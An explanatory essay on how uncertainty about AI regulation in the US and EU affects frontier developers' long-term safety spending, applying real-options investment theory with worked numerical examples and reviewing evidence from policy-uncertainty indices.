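# How uncertainty about regulation affects AI developers' long-term investment in safety

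## What do "regulatory uncertainty" and "long-term safety investment" mean for an AI developer?

A firm faces regulatory uncertainty when it does not know which rules will apply to it, when they will start, how officials will enforce them, or whether they will last. Economists study this uncertainty mainly because it affects investment. When a firm pays for a factory or a ten-year research programme, its return depends on future rules as well as current ones. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), now face a similar problem. They must decide how much to spend on keeping their models safe and secure, but part of that spending takes years to produce results, and the rules that might require or reward it have changed several times since 2023.

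### How the rules have changed

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress did not replace it with a general AI statute, but California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of large models to have protocols for preventing a catastrophe, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against such state laws. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Illinois still enacted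 a frontier-model law in July 2026.

The European Union kept its AI Act but moved some of the dates. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The November midterm elections then gave Democrats the House of Representatives from January 2027. Many members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but Trump prefers light ones and could veto any bill (Londono, 2026,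 *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

### Uncertainty and strictness

Strictness, or how much a rule demands, is easy to confuse with uncertainty because the two often occur together and companies complain about both. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) distinguishes the two. It defines uncertainty as a lack of clarity about what the rules are or how officials will apply or enforce them, and argues that this disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. Its evidence comes from European privacy law, medical devices, nanomedicine and corporate research budgets. None of it measures spending on AI safety, so the paper's definition is more useful here than its conclusion. The definition should also cover doubt about whether a perfectly clear rule will still be in place in three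 years.

A hypothetical example shows how a rule's strictness differs from uncertainty about it. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $100 million a year if it stays in force and nothing if a court strikes it down, and let *p* be the probability that it stays. The expected annual cost, *p* × $100 million, is a rough measure of strictness. The standard deviation of the annual cost, $100 million × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), is a rough measure of uncertainty.

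| Chance the rule stays | Expected cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | $0 |
| 50% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $30 million |

The rule is strictest in the top row, where there is no uncertainty. Uncertainty is greatest when the odds of repeal are even, and it shrinks again once repeal becomes likely. News that a rule may be repealed therefore changes the uncertainty and lowers the expected strictness at the same time. If a developer cuts its safety budget after such news, an observer cannot tell from the cut alone whether the developer is waiting for clarity or has concluded that the law will require less.

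Actual rules also show that strictness and uncertainty are separate. Illinois has the most demanding of the three state frontier laws, since it alone requires an annual audit by an independent third party. But the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a developer can plan for both as long as the law stands. The executive order of June 2026 is milder but was harder to predict. It lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, and participation is voluntary. Newsday reported that Trump signed it less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy over concern that it could weaken America's technological lead, so two weeks before the signing developers could not have been confident whether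 the scheme would exist.

A delay can also be compatible with certainty. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated during the negotiations over the European postponement, Ireland asked for fixed, predictable extensions and called them essential for legal certainty. The final text sets fixed dates, but legislators moved an earlier fixed date, August 2026, so a cautious compliance officer may now trust any date in the Act less.

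### Four things a developer may not know

The most basic uncertainty is whether a rule will exist at all, as with US federal law on frontier models. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill from the following month that would go much further, letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judges capable of catastrophic harm. A developer planning its 2028 budget has to estimate the probability of each proposal passing and of nothing passing.

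Even after a law passes, a company may know when it must comply but not what it must do. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but left most of the details of compliance to technical standards, which came late. The European Parliament and Council give this delay as a main reason for the postponement, because without standards, and with national authorities not yet in place, compliance was costing more than they had expected. They also concede that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for providers to tell whether their own system counted as one, and therefore whether it was high-risk.

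Enforcement is also uncertain. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint, as summarised in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people adequately. If the case reaches judgment, a court will decide what protection would have been adequate, well after OpenAI settled its security budget. Until then, other developers won't know the answer either, and they have to guess how far a state official will press such a claim.

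The last doubt is whether a rule will survive the next government or the next court case. A reversal, meaning the repeal, suspension or replacement of a rule by a later government, legislature or court, can come from several directions. Executive Order 14110 fell to a new president. Federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note. Colorado's AI Act had a stranger life. The state enacted it in May 2024 to make developers of high-risk systems guard against discrimination through risk-management programmes and impact assessments, then delayed it until at least June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement built around notices to consumers. A developer that had built the full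 risk-management programme in 2024 would have prepared for duties that never bound it. (The Act dealt with bias in decisions such as hiring, and not with catastrophic risk, so it is an example of how reversals happen more than of frontier safety policy.)

A single law can also be uncertain in more than one way. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, a developer subject to such a law faces uncertainty about both its enforcement and its survival.

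### Change over time and the patchwork

Lawyers and lobbyists often use "uncertainty" for a different problem, usually called a "patchwork", in which different places have different rules at the same time. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses "patchwork" to describe the state laws, which now include one from Illinois. The word fits less well than it seems to for frontier developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine even calls them a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

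Very few state AI bills tell a frontier developer how to test or guard a model, so the number of bills, which makes the regulatory patchwork look alarming, is a poor measure of the safety rules a developer faces. According to a tally cited by Curl and Rozenshtein, state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's total, and enacted almost 150. The bills cover subjects as different as deepfakes and biased decision systems, and Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press lumps them all together as "AI legislation".

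A patchwork of known rules adds costs, but a firm can often manage it by meeting the strictest version everywhere, provided that the rules do not contradict one another. This approach does not work for changes over time, because nobody can comply with a rule that has not been written. Such changes produce what may be called compliance churn, the repeated cost of adapting to rules that keep changing. Each problem also makes the other worse. As more states legislate, pressure grows for federal preemption, in which a single federal law replaces state laws on the same subject, and the prospect of preemption makes every existing state law look less permanent.

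The wording of the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, could determine whether states can add their own rules for AI developers. One section would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which might prevent a state from copying the Illinois audit. In November 2026 Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. The state could then go ahead if its law counted as more protective, but it is unclear who would decide that.

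### Durable safety investment

Durable safety investment is spending on safety that pays off over years and that the developer cannot easily undo. A hardened facility for storing models is durable because the company would lose much of the money if it changed its mind, while a testing contract that it can cancel next month is not. Economists call the unrecoverable part of an investment a sunk cost. When sunk costs are large and the rules are uncertain, a developer can benefit from holding off until it knows more, and economists call this benefit the value of waiting.

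The main forms it takes at an AI developer are these:

- Alignment research, the attempt to make models reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its results may be years away, and a research team is slow to rebuild once it has scattered.
- Testing capacity: the staff, tools and simulated environments that a developer needs to find out whether a new model could, say, break into a company network or help someone make a biological weapon.
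- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model.
- Incident reporting, which takes monitoring systems and investigators as well as a form to send to the authorities.
- Outside audits. Besides the auditor's fee, the developer pays to keep records and grant access in such a way that a stranger can check its claims.
- Reserved computing power, a share of chips set aside for safety work and therefore unavailable for training or selling products.
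- Binding promises, which cost almost nothing on the day a company makes them and a great deal on the day that keeping one means holding back a finished model.

A safety commitment is any public promise by a developer to do or refrain from something for safety's sake, whether or not a court could enforce it. Many developers have put theirs into a safety framework, a published document that lists the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. A framework is durable only to the extent that a statute, a contract or concern for its reputation deters the company from abandoning it. If the company can quietly rewrite the framework a few months later, it is no more a long-term investment than the cancellable testing contract.

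Regulation affects these items differently. Illinois will require outside audits, so whether an audit is mandatory or optional for a developer there depends on what happens to one statute. Alignment research is less closely tied to law. A developer may fund it because it expects future rules to require safer models, because customers want them, or because its own staff are worried, and only the first motive depends on predicting what legislators will do. Companies also seldom publish separate figures for any of this spending. Their promises and frameworks are much easier for outsiders to see, so much of the reasoning about AI developers has to rely on evidence from industries that report their spending in more detail.

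Three questions about those developers remain. Does expecting reversals discourage them from making durable safety investments and binding commitments? Do frequent rule changes favour large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more revenue? And does uncertainty encourage jurisdiction shopping, in which a company seeks the rules it prefers by choosing where to locate, train, release or be regulated?

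## Why might a firm postpone an investment when a rule may be reversed?

Suppose a rule requires developers to build a costly safety facility, and a court will decide next year whether the rule stands. A developer that builds now may end up with a facility it does not need. If it waits, it will know the ruling before it spends anything, but it will go without the facility for a year. The economic theory of irreversible investment covers such choices. Its best-known result is that a firm may do better to postpone a project even when it expects the project to make money and does not mind taking risks.

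### What makes waiting valuable

Dixit and Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (1997), they explain that waiting is valuable when a firm is uncertain about future profits, cannot recover some of the cost if it changes its mind, and can choose when to invest. If any one of these conditions is missing, the usual reason to wait disappears. A firm that already knew how the court would rule would have nothing to learn by waiting. If it could get all its money back, it could build at once and undo the decision after bad news. And if it had to build now or never, it could use the test taught in business schools and invest whenever a project's expected value is at least as large as its cost.

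A firm that can wait may do better to postpone an investment even if it is worth more than it costs, as an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows. A widget factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 after subtracting the cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm gives up the first year's sales. Waiting would still be better if the firm could hedge against a fall in the price, so its reason for waiting is not a dislike of risk. Pindyck points out that unpredictable government policy could take the place of the widget price in this example.

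Bernanke (1983), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had used the same trade-off to explain why investment across a whole economy rises and falls. In that paper, firms weigh the extra returns from committing early against the information they would gain by waiting. The working-paper version, Bernanke (1980), distinguishes what an investor can learn by waiting from what the investor will learn only after investing. Only the first gives a reason to delay. A firm that is unsure about a rule therefore has a reason to wait for a scheduled court ruling or a vote in Congress, because it expects to know more soon afterwards, but not if it expects to be just as unsure next year.

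### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safety facility costs 100, and the firm cannot recover any of the money. If the rule requiring the facility survives, the facility is worth 180 to the firm. If the rule is repealed, it is still worth 60, because some customers would pay for the extra safety. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the example ignores discounting.

Building now yields ½ × 180 + ½ × 60 − 100 = 20.

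Waiting, and building only if the rule survives, yields ½ × (180 − 100) = 40.

The facility passes the ordinary investment test because its expected net value is positive, at 20, but the firm gains another 20 by waiting. Waiting lets the firm avoid building a facility that loses value if the rule is repealed. There is a one-half chance of repeal, in which case a firm that had already built would have paid 100 for something worth 60. The expected loss avoided is therefore half of 40, or 20.

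So far waiting has been treated as free, which is seldom true. While it waits, the firm might pay fines, lose a customer or suffer a break-in that the facility would have prevented. Let *D* be the total cost of delay, *p* the chance that the rule survives, *I* the cost of the facility, *S* its value if the rule survives and *V* its value after repeal, with *S* > *I* > *V*.

Building now yields *pS* + (1 − *p*)*V* − *I*.

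Waiting yields *p*(*S* − *I*) − *D*.

The term *pS* appears in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the condition for building now:

*D* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*I* − *V*)

The firm should build now only if delay costs at least as much as the chance of repeal multiplied by the loss it would suffer after repeal, which in the example is ½ × 40 = 20. Bernanke's more general version of this rule is to commit only if the costs of delay exceed the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

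The form of the delay cost also matters. If waiting only raises the facility's price, that price would have to rise from 100 to 140 before the firm preferred to build now, because the firm pays the higher price only in the half of cases where it ends up building.

If the rule already binds and officials enforce it, the fines alone may exceed the threshold and leave the firm no practical choice. The theory therefore applies most to duties that have not yet begun, rules that officials rarely enforce, and safety spending beyond what the law requires. Colorado's original AI Act is an example of duties that had not yet begun, because the state replaced it before they took effect.

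### The bad news principle

The condition for building now does not depend on *S*, the facility's value if the rule survives. If that value were 1,000 rather than 180, building now would yield 430 and waiting 450, so the gain from waiting would still be 20. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle": the choice between investing now and waiting depends on how bad the possible bad news is, not on how good the possible good news is.

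Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why a firm might wait. Once good news arrives, the firm earns the same profits whether it invested early or waited, so those profits give it no reason to prefer either choice. The two choices differ only in the period before the good news, or in the whole future if it never comes. Maoz derives from this the odd result that a rule that takes money only from firms with very high profits makes a project less valuable but need not change the point at which a firm invests.

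The survival value still helps determine whether the facility is worth building at all, because a project that fails the ordinary test is a bad one whatever the cost of delay. Among projects that pass, a promise to compensate the firm after a repeal would bring construction forward, but a bigger reward for compliance would not. If the government promised to pay 40 after a repeal, *V* would rise to 100, the firm could no longer lose by building early, and the threshold would fall to zero.

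The threshold also falls as the firm becomes more confident that the rule will survive, but it reaches zero only when survival is certain. At *p* = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1 × 40 = 4, a fifth of what it was at even odds, so even a small cost of delay is enough to make the firm build.

### Uncertainty or a lower expected benefit?

When repeal is more likely, the facility's expected benefit is lower and the firm has more reason to wait, so changing *p* in the example changes both at once.

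| Chance the rule survives | Build now | Wait, if waiting is free | Delay cost needed to justify building now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | −28 | 8 | 36 |

When the rule has a 50% chance of surviving, the facility is worth building now, and the firm holds back only because waiting is worth more. At 10%, building now would lose money on average, so the firm would refuse even if it could never build later. The reason for holding back changes at a survival chance of one third, where building now breaks even on average. The threshold in the last column keeps rising as repeal becomes more likely, even though the firm is less uncertain at 10% than at 50%, so the threshold reflects more than uncertainty.

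Greater uncertainty can increase the gain from waiting even when the facility's expected value stays at 120 and building now yields 20. If the facility is certain to be worth 120, waiting also yields 20, so the firm gains nothing by delaying. If it is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60, waiting yields 40, a gain of 20. If it is equally likely to be worth 220 or 20, waiting yields 60, a gain of 40.

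In *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (1989), the economist Dani Rodrik calculates how the chance of reversal reduces the expected benefit of investing in an industry that an economic reform has made more profitable. An investor pays a cost to enter the industry and, if the government reverses the reform, another to leave. To make investing worthwhile, the reform must raise the yearly return by at least the yearly chance of reversal multiplied by the sum of the two costs. If those costs total three-quarters of the price of the capital, a 10% yearly chance of reversal works like a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the return, and a 20% chance like a tax of 15 points. A reform that raised returns by 10 points would then give no net incentive to invest if the yearly chance of reversal were above 13.3%.

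The 7.5-point tax in Rodrik's model covers the expected loss from reversal, so it belongs in the ordinary test of whether to invest. It is separate from the value of waiting, although both depend on sunk costs. The model's chance of reversal stays the same each year, so an investor who waits a year and finds the reform still in place faces the same odds as before. A lasting suspicion that any AI law might be reversed some day would affect a developer mainly through this tax. A court case due for decision next spring would add a reason to wait, because the developer could learn the outcome before investing.

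The percentages also rest on assumed costs, not observed behaviour. Pindyck, writing a year after Rodrik, called the gap between theory and evidence "disturbing" because the models did not show how large the effects of uncertainty were in practice. Later economists tried to measure these effects using company accounts and counts of newspaper articles.

Rodrik also argues that firms that have invested in a reform lobby to keep it, so heavy investment makes reversal less likely. If firms expect a reversal and hold back, nobody has much reason to defend the policy, and it may collapse because people expected it to. The same policy could therefore be secure or fragile depending on what firms expect. By the same reasoning, AI developers that had already paid to comply with a safety rule might defend it, if only to stop rivals from avoiding the cost.

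Firms' spending after a rule is upheld or reversed may help show whether they had been waiting or had expected less benefit from investing. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a firm that knows the date of a tax reform but not the new rate. The firm always stops investing for a time before it learns the rate, saves up projects and cash, and then invests in a burst. The pause is short if the uncertainty is small, and it does not start immediately if the reform is far off. A firm that had stopped investing only because its projects seemed less valuable would have no such backlog. A burst of spending after a ruling therefore suggests, but does not prove, that firms had been waiting. If the rule unexpectedly survives, the expected benefit of complying also rises, and this alone would increase spending.

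### Where the prediction weakens or reverses

The worked example assumes that a firm can recover nothing. If it could sell the facility for 90 after a repeal, *V* would be 90 and the threshold only 5. In *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) treat the chance to sell as an option that makes a firm more willing to invest now, while the chance to expand later makes it less willing. Most projects offer some of each, according to Dixit and Pindyck, so the net effect is ambiguous. But a firm may find it hard to sell when it most needs to. Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a steel plant, which its owner will want to sell when the steel market is depressed and nobody will pay much for it. Safety equipment built only to satisfy a rule would be similarly hard to sell after a repeal, because no potential buyer would still need it to comply.

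Waiting also makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there later. In Stokey's model, each project belongs to one firm. If several firms could take the same project, they would race to be first, because any firm that waited could lose it. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that the threat of a rival moving first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it. When each firm's return also depends on whether others invest, greater uncertainty can even speed up investment.

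In the worked example, if waiting carried a 50% risk of losing the opportunity altogether, it would yield 20 instead of 40, and the firm would be indifferent between waiting and investing now. If the rule had a 90% chance of surviving, a risk of about 6% would be enough to make the firm indifferent. This exception fits a scarce building site or a patent better than most protective spending. A competitor that builds its own safety facility does not stop the firm from building one later, though it may win customers who insist on such protection in the meantime.

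Long construction times weaken the bad news principle, because it assumes that a firm can start earning as soon as good news arrives, and a firm that needs several years to build cannot. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* emphasises that such a firm may also be able to abandon a half-finished project, which limits its loss from bad news. Suppose the firm can pay 20 now for the first stage of the facility and 80 next year, after the court has ruled. Following a repeal it would stop, because spending the remaining 80 would give it a facility worth only 60, and it would lose 20 instead of 40. Starting now yields ½ × 80 − ½ × 20 = 30. Suppose also that waiting makes the facility open late, which reduces its value under survival by a fifth, from 180 to 144. Waiting then yields only ½ × 44 = 22, so the firm should start now. The value under survival again affects the decision,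 because a firm that waits loses part of it.

This exception depends on how long construction takes. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modifies a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange. Uncertainty reduces investment when the construction lag is short. With a long enough lag, investment first rises and then falls as uncertainty increases, and a longer lag widens the range over which it rises. The effect on timing may be modest, however. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, long lags make investment much less sensitive to uncertainty, and for plausible values firms invest only slightly earlier and build smaller plants.

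Crouzet and Eberly show that uncertainty can cause investment to rise when a firm can discover a project's value only by investing in it. The firm starts the project to learn its value, and can abandon it if the results are bad. One example is a research programme that may or may not produce a working safety technique. Investing doesn't reveal how a lawsuit will end, since the court will rule whether or not the firm has spent any money. Early spending can still create an option when the uncertainty is legal. For example, a firm might pay engineers to design a facility now so that it can build quickly if the rule survives. The design would cost a small fraction of what the firm would lose by building too soon.

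Firms may hurry to invest if the threatened policy pays them at the moment they invest. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1994) models tax rates that stay constant for years and then jump. In the model, this uncertainty speeds investment up, whereas uncertainty about prices slows it down. The facility example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the government paid half the building cost for as long as the rule stood. Building now would yield 70, while waiting would yield only 65, because a repeal would end the subsidy and the facility would no longer be worth building. Firms have no such reason to hurry when a rule's benefits arrive over many years.

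In all these cases, the rule either survives or disappears, but legislators can also replace it with a stricter one. The effect on early investment then depends on whether the firm's existing work counts under the new rule. Suppose the rule has a ½ chance of surviving unchanged, a ¼ chance of repeal and a ¼ chance of replacement by a stricter rule. If the stricter rule requires more of the same kind of protection, the existing facility becomes more valuable. This outcome is good news, so it drops out of the calculation and the threshold is ¼ × 40 = 10. If the stricter rule requires a different design, and the firm can reuse only 20 worth of the old facility, the threshold is ¼ × 40 + ¼ × 80 = 30. Building early is much riskier in the second case, even though the chance of a stricter rule is the same.

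Bernanke describes a similar problem in an energy-importing economy whose suppliers have formed a cartel that may not last. Energy-intensive machines are the better investment if the cartel collapses, and energy-saving ones if it survives. Both kinds always earn something, while idle money earns nothing, but investors may still stop buying either until the cartel's future is clearer because they are afraid of choosing the wrong one.

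A firm in that position can sometimes pay more for a design that suits several outcomes. Suppose an adaptable facility cost 110 instead of 100, and the firm could reuse 80 worth of it under the stricter rule instead of 20. Building now would yield 15 rather than 10, so delay would have to cost only 25, rather than 30, to justify building now.

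## How is policy uncertainty measured, and what does it do to investment and research?

Policy uncertainty can't be observed directly, so most economists testing whether it makes firms postpone investment have used newspaper coverage or elections as a substitute. Firms tend to spend less on buildings and equipment when newspapers write more about uncertain policy, but economists disagree about how much of the drop the uncertainty causes. Studies of research spending, which resembles AI safety work more closely, contradict one another.

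### Counting newspaper articles

The best-known measure is the Economic Policy Uncertainty (EPU) index, which Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) introduced in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*. For the United States, they search the archives of ten large newspapers for articles that contain at least one term from each of three groups:

- Economy: "economic" or "economy".
- Uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty".
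- Policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House", and variants such as "regulatory".

A newspaper that prints more articles will produce more matches, so they divide each month's matches by the total number of articles in that paper. Call this share *X* for a given paper and month. It swings more at some papers than at others, so they also divide it by its standard deviation at that paper, *σ*, over the years 1985 to 2009. They then average the results across the ten papers and rescale:

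EPU = 100 × (average of *X*/*σ* across the ten papers) ÷ *M*

Here *M* is the mean of that average from 1985 to 2009, so the index has a mean of 100 over those years. A reading of 200 means that such articles are about twice as common as they were then, not that any particular firm is twice as unsure about policy.

An article can mention the White House and an uncertain economy without connecting them. To find out how often this happens, Baker and colleagues trained teams of students to read 12,009 newspaper articles published between 1900 and 2012, using a 65-page guide. The students recorded whether each article discussed uncertainty about economic policy and, if so, which policy words it used. The economists then tested about 32,000 combinations of the 15 most common words and kept the six-term set with the lowest combined rate of false matches and missed articles. From 1985 to 2012, an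 index based on computer searches has a quarterly correlation of 0.86 with one based on the students' judgements. The difference between the two indices is almost unrelated to economic growth. Political slant also seems to matter little, since indices from the five most Republican newspapers and the five most Democratic ones have a correlation of 0.92.

However, the students read only articles that already contained the economy and uncertainty terms, so the audit could not find relevant articles that lacked them. The index doesn't count such articles, so it can miss major political events. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the federal government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index shows no large spike. A story about whether a court will strike down a frontier-model law would likewise count only if it contained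 the required terms.

Only 5% of the articles that the students judged relevant were mainly about a decline in policy uncertainty, so the index falls mostly when reporters stop writing about a subject. They may stop because a rule has been settled or because they lost interest before it was.

### How much of the index is about regulation?

Baker and colleagues also built indices for 11 categories of policy by counting only the EPU articles that contained extra words, such as "health care" or "hospital". From 1985 to 2014, the fiscal category, which covers taxes and government spending, accounted for 46% of all EPU articles, monetary policy for 28% and regulation for 17%. The categories overlap, but the overall index reflects taxes, spending and interest rates more than regulation.

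According to *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), if different kinds of coverage have different effects on an outcome, a regression on the overall policy uncertainty index estimates roughly a weighted average of those effects. The weights depend on how common each kind of article is and how much its frequency varies. A large effect of tax disputes could therefore make regulatory uncertainty look harmful even if it had no effect, and the reverse could also happen.

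A more detailed index for American AI law would have to separate state from federal policy. In *State-Level Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Davis and Levy (2022) did this for economic policy in general, using nearly 3,500 local newspapers. For each state, they built one index of uncertainty arising from state and local sources, another for national and international sources, and a third that combines them.

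### Investment by firms that depend on government

To separate policy uncertainty from general bad news, Baker and colleagues compared firms that depend on the federal government to different degrees. They matched listed companies to their federal contracts from 2000 to 2013 and calculated the share of each industry's revenue that came from those contracts. The share was 78% for guided missiles and space vehicles, 9% for heavy construction, and small in most other industries. For health services, they instead used the government's share of national health spending, about 44%.

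They then estimated the following relationship for about 21,600 firms between 1985 and 2012:

investment rate = *β* × (change in log EPU) × (government share of revenue) + controls + firm effects + quarter effects

The investment rate is a firm's capital spending in a quarter divided by its existing plant and equipment. The firm effects control for lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effects control for anything that changes investment equally at all of them, such as the average effect of a recession. The regression then tests whether firms that rely more on government cut investment more when the index rises.

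When the policy uncertainty index rises, firms that sell more to the government cut investment more, with *β* estimated at −0.032. Between 2006 and 2012 the index rose by 135%, or 0.856 in logarithms. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, the estimate implies that the quarterly investment rate fell by 0.032 × 0.856 × 0.25, or 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. The same rise implies a one-time drop of 4.6 percentage points in annual employment growth. The estimated effect on sales was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, which fits the theory, because a firm can postpone new commitments while running its existing business.

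The category indices give a closer comparison for AI developers, whose uncertainty is mainly about their regulator, while a missile maker's is mainly about its biggest customer, the government. The estimates imply that when the health-care index doubles, the investment rate at health-care firms is about 0.8 percentage points lower. For financial firms and the financial-regulation index, the implied fall is only about 0.1 points. Financial firms' share prices respond more clearly, as the same doubling goes with a rise of about 10% in the volatility that options traders expect from those shares. Financial firms sell very little to the government, so Baker and colleagues read this result as evidence that uncertainty about regulation itself moves share prices.

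If firms cut investment because waiting has value, those whose spending is hardest to undo should cut the most. Gulen and Ion (2016) tested this in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, using the EPU index and the accounts of American listed companies. When policy uncertainty rose, investment fell more at firms with more sunk capital, as the theory predicts, and also at firms more dependent on government spending. This is some of the best evidence that the delay described by Bernanke and by Dixit and Pindyck happens in practice. It also suggests that a developer would postpone building a hardened facility more readily than signing a testing contract it can cancel, although the study did not examine either kind of spending.

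To study the economy as a whole, Baker and colleagues used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables. They considered a 90-point rise in the index, which is the increase from its 2005–2006 average to its 2011–2012 average. In the US data, gross investment falls by about 6% after such a rise, industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%. Across 12 countries, industrial production falls by about 1% after the same rise, and unemployment increases by about a quarter of a percentage point.

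### Do bad times cause policy uncertainty?

A recession could produce all these economy-wide patterns even if uncertainty had no effect. Firms would invest less because demand was weak, politicians would argue about what to do, and newspapers would report the argument. Baker, Bloom and Davis acknowledge this problem. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to their model, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third to a half, depending on which variable they allowed to move first. Their wording also became more careful between the 2015 working paper, where they wrote that policy uncertainty "reduces" investment in sensitive industries, and the 2016 article, where they wrote that it "is associated with" reduced investment.

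Akey, Julio and Liu (2023) made this objection much more forcefully in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*. They used past wages, prices, employment, industrial production, consumer sentiment and GDP to predict each of 12 text-based uncertainty measures, including the EPU index. For most of the measures, these past conditions explained more than half of the variation over time. They then split each measure into the part that past conditions predicted and the remainder, and tested which was associated with lower corporate investment.

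Only the predictable part of policy uncertainty lowered investment. The unpredictable part had no effect in most tests and sometimes a positive one, even though it included large jumps around the September 11 attacks, the debt-ceiling dispute and presidential elections. In a separate model, bad economic news later raised measured uncertainty, but jumps in measured uncertainty did not worsen economic conditions.

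Akey and colleagues do not conclude that uncertainty is harmless. The predictable part may contain real uncertainty whose effects nobody can separate from those of a weak economy. Uncertainty might also have helped weaken the economy, in which case controlling for past conditions removes some of the effect the test is meant to find.

Comparing firms is a better reply, because a recession that hurts all firms equally doesn't affect the comparison. A recession might still hurt government contractors more, for example by leading to budget cuts. Baker and colleagues therefore controlled for forecasts of federal purchases and, in another test, for purchases over the following three years, and exposed firms still cut investment more. Gulen and Ion instead used Canada, whose economy shares many shocks with the American one. They removed the movements that the US index shared with its Canadian counterpart,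 and the remaining movements still predicted lower investment.

Both sides could be right. Policy news unrelated to the economy may not change investment by the average firm, which has little at stake, but may still affect a defence contractor or a hospital chain. A frontier developer facing a law written for frontier developers is more like the hospital chain than the average firm. However, the 6% fall in national investment is best treated as a description of what tends to follow a rise in the index, because much of the fall may be due to the slumps that raise the index.

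Elections avoid part of the problem because the calendar usually fixes their dates, whatever the economy is doing. Brandon Julio, one of the three critics, had earlier found with Youngsuk Yook that investment falls around national elections. Baker and colleagues found that, across 62 national elections, the EPU index was about 17% higher on average in the month of the vote. But an election puts almost every policy in doubt at once and usually settles who will govern on a known date. It is a much better model for a developer waiting for a scheduled court ruling than for one who suspects that any AI law might be repealed some day.

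### Does research spending fall too?

Safety research is a different kind of investment from a factory. A developer spends most of the money on staff and computing time and cannot get it back, but it can stop a programme halfway. The results may also be useful under several possible sets of rules. In theory, uncertainty could therefore lead a firm to wait until it knows what the rules will reward, or to start early because research gives it more options later.

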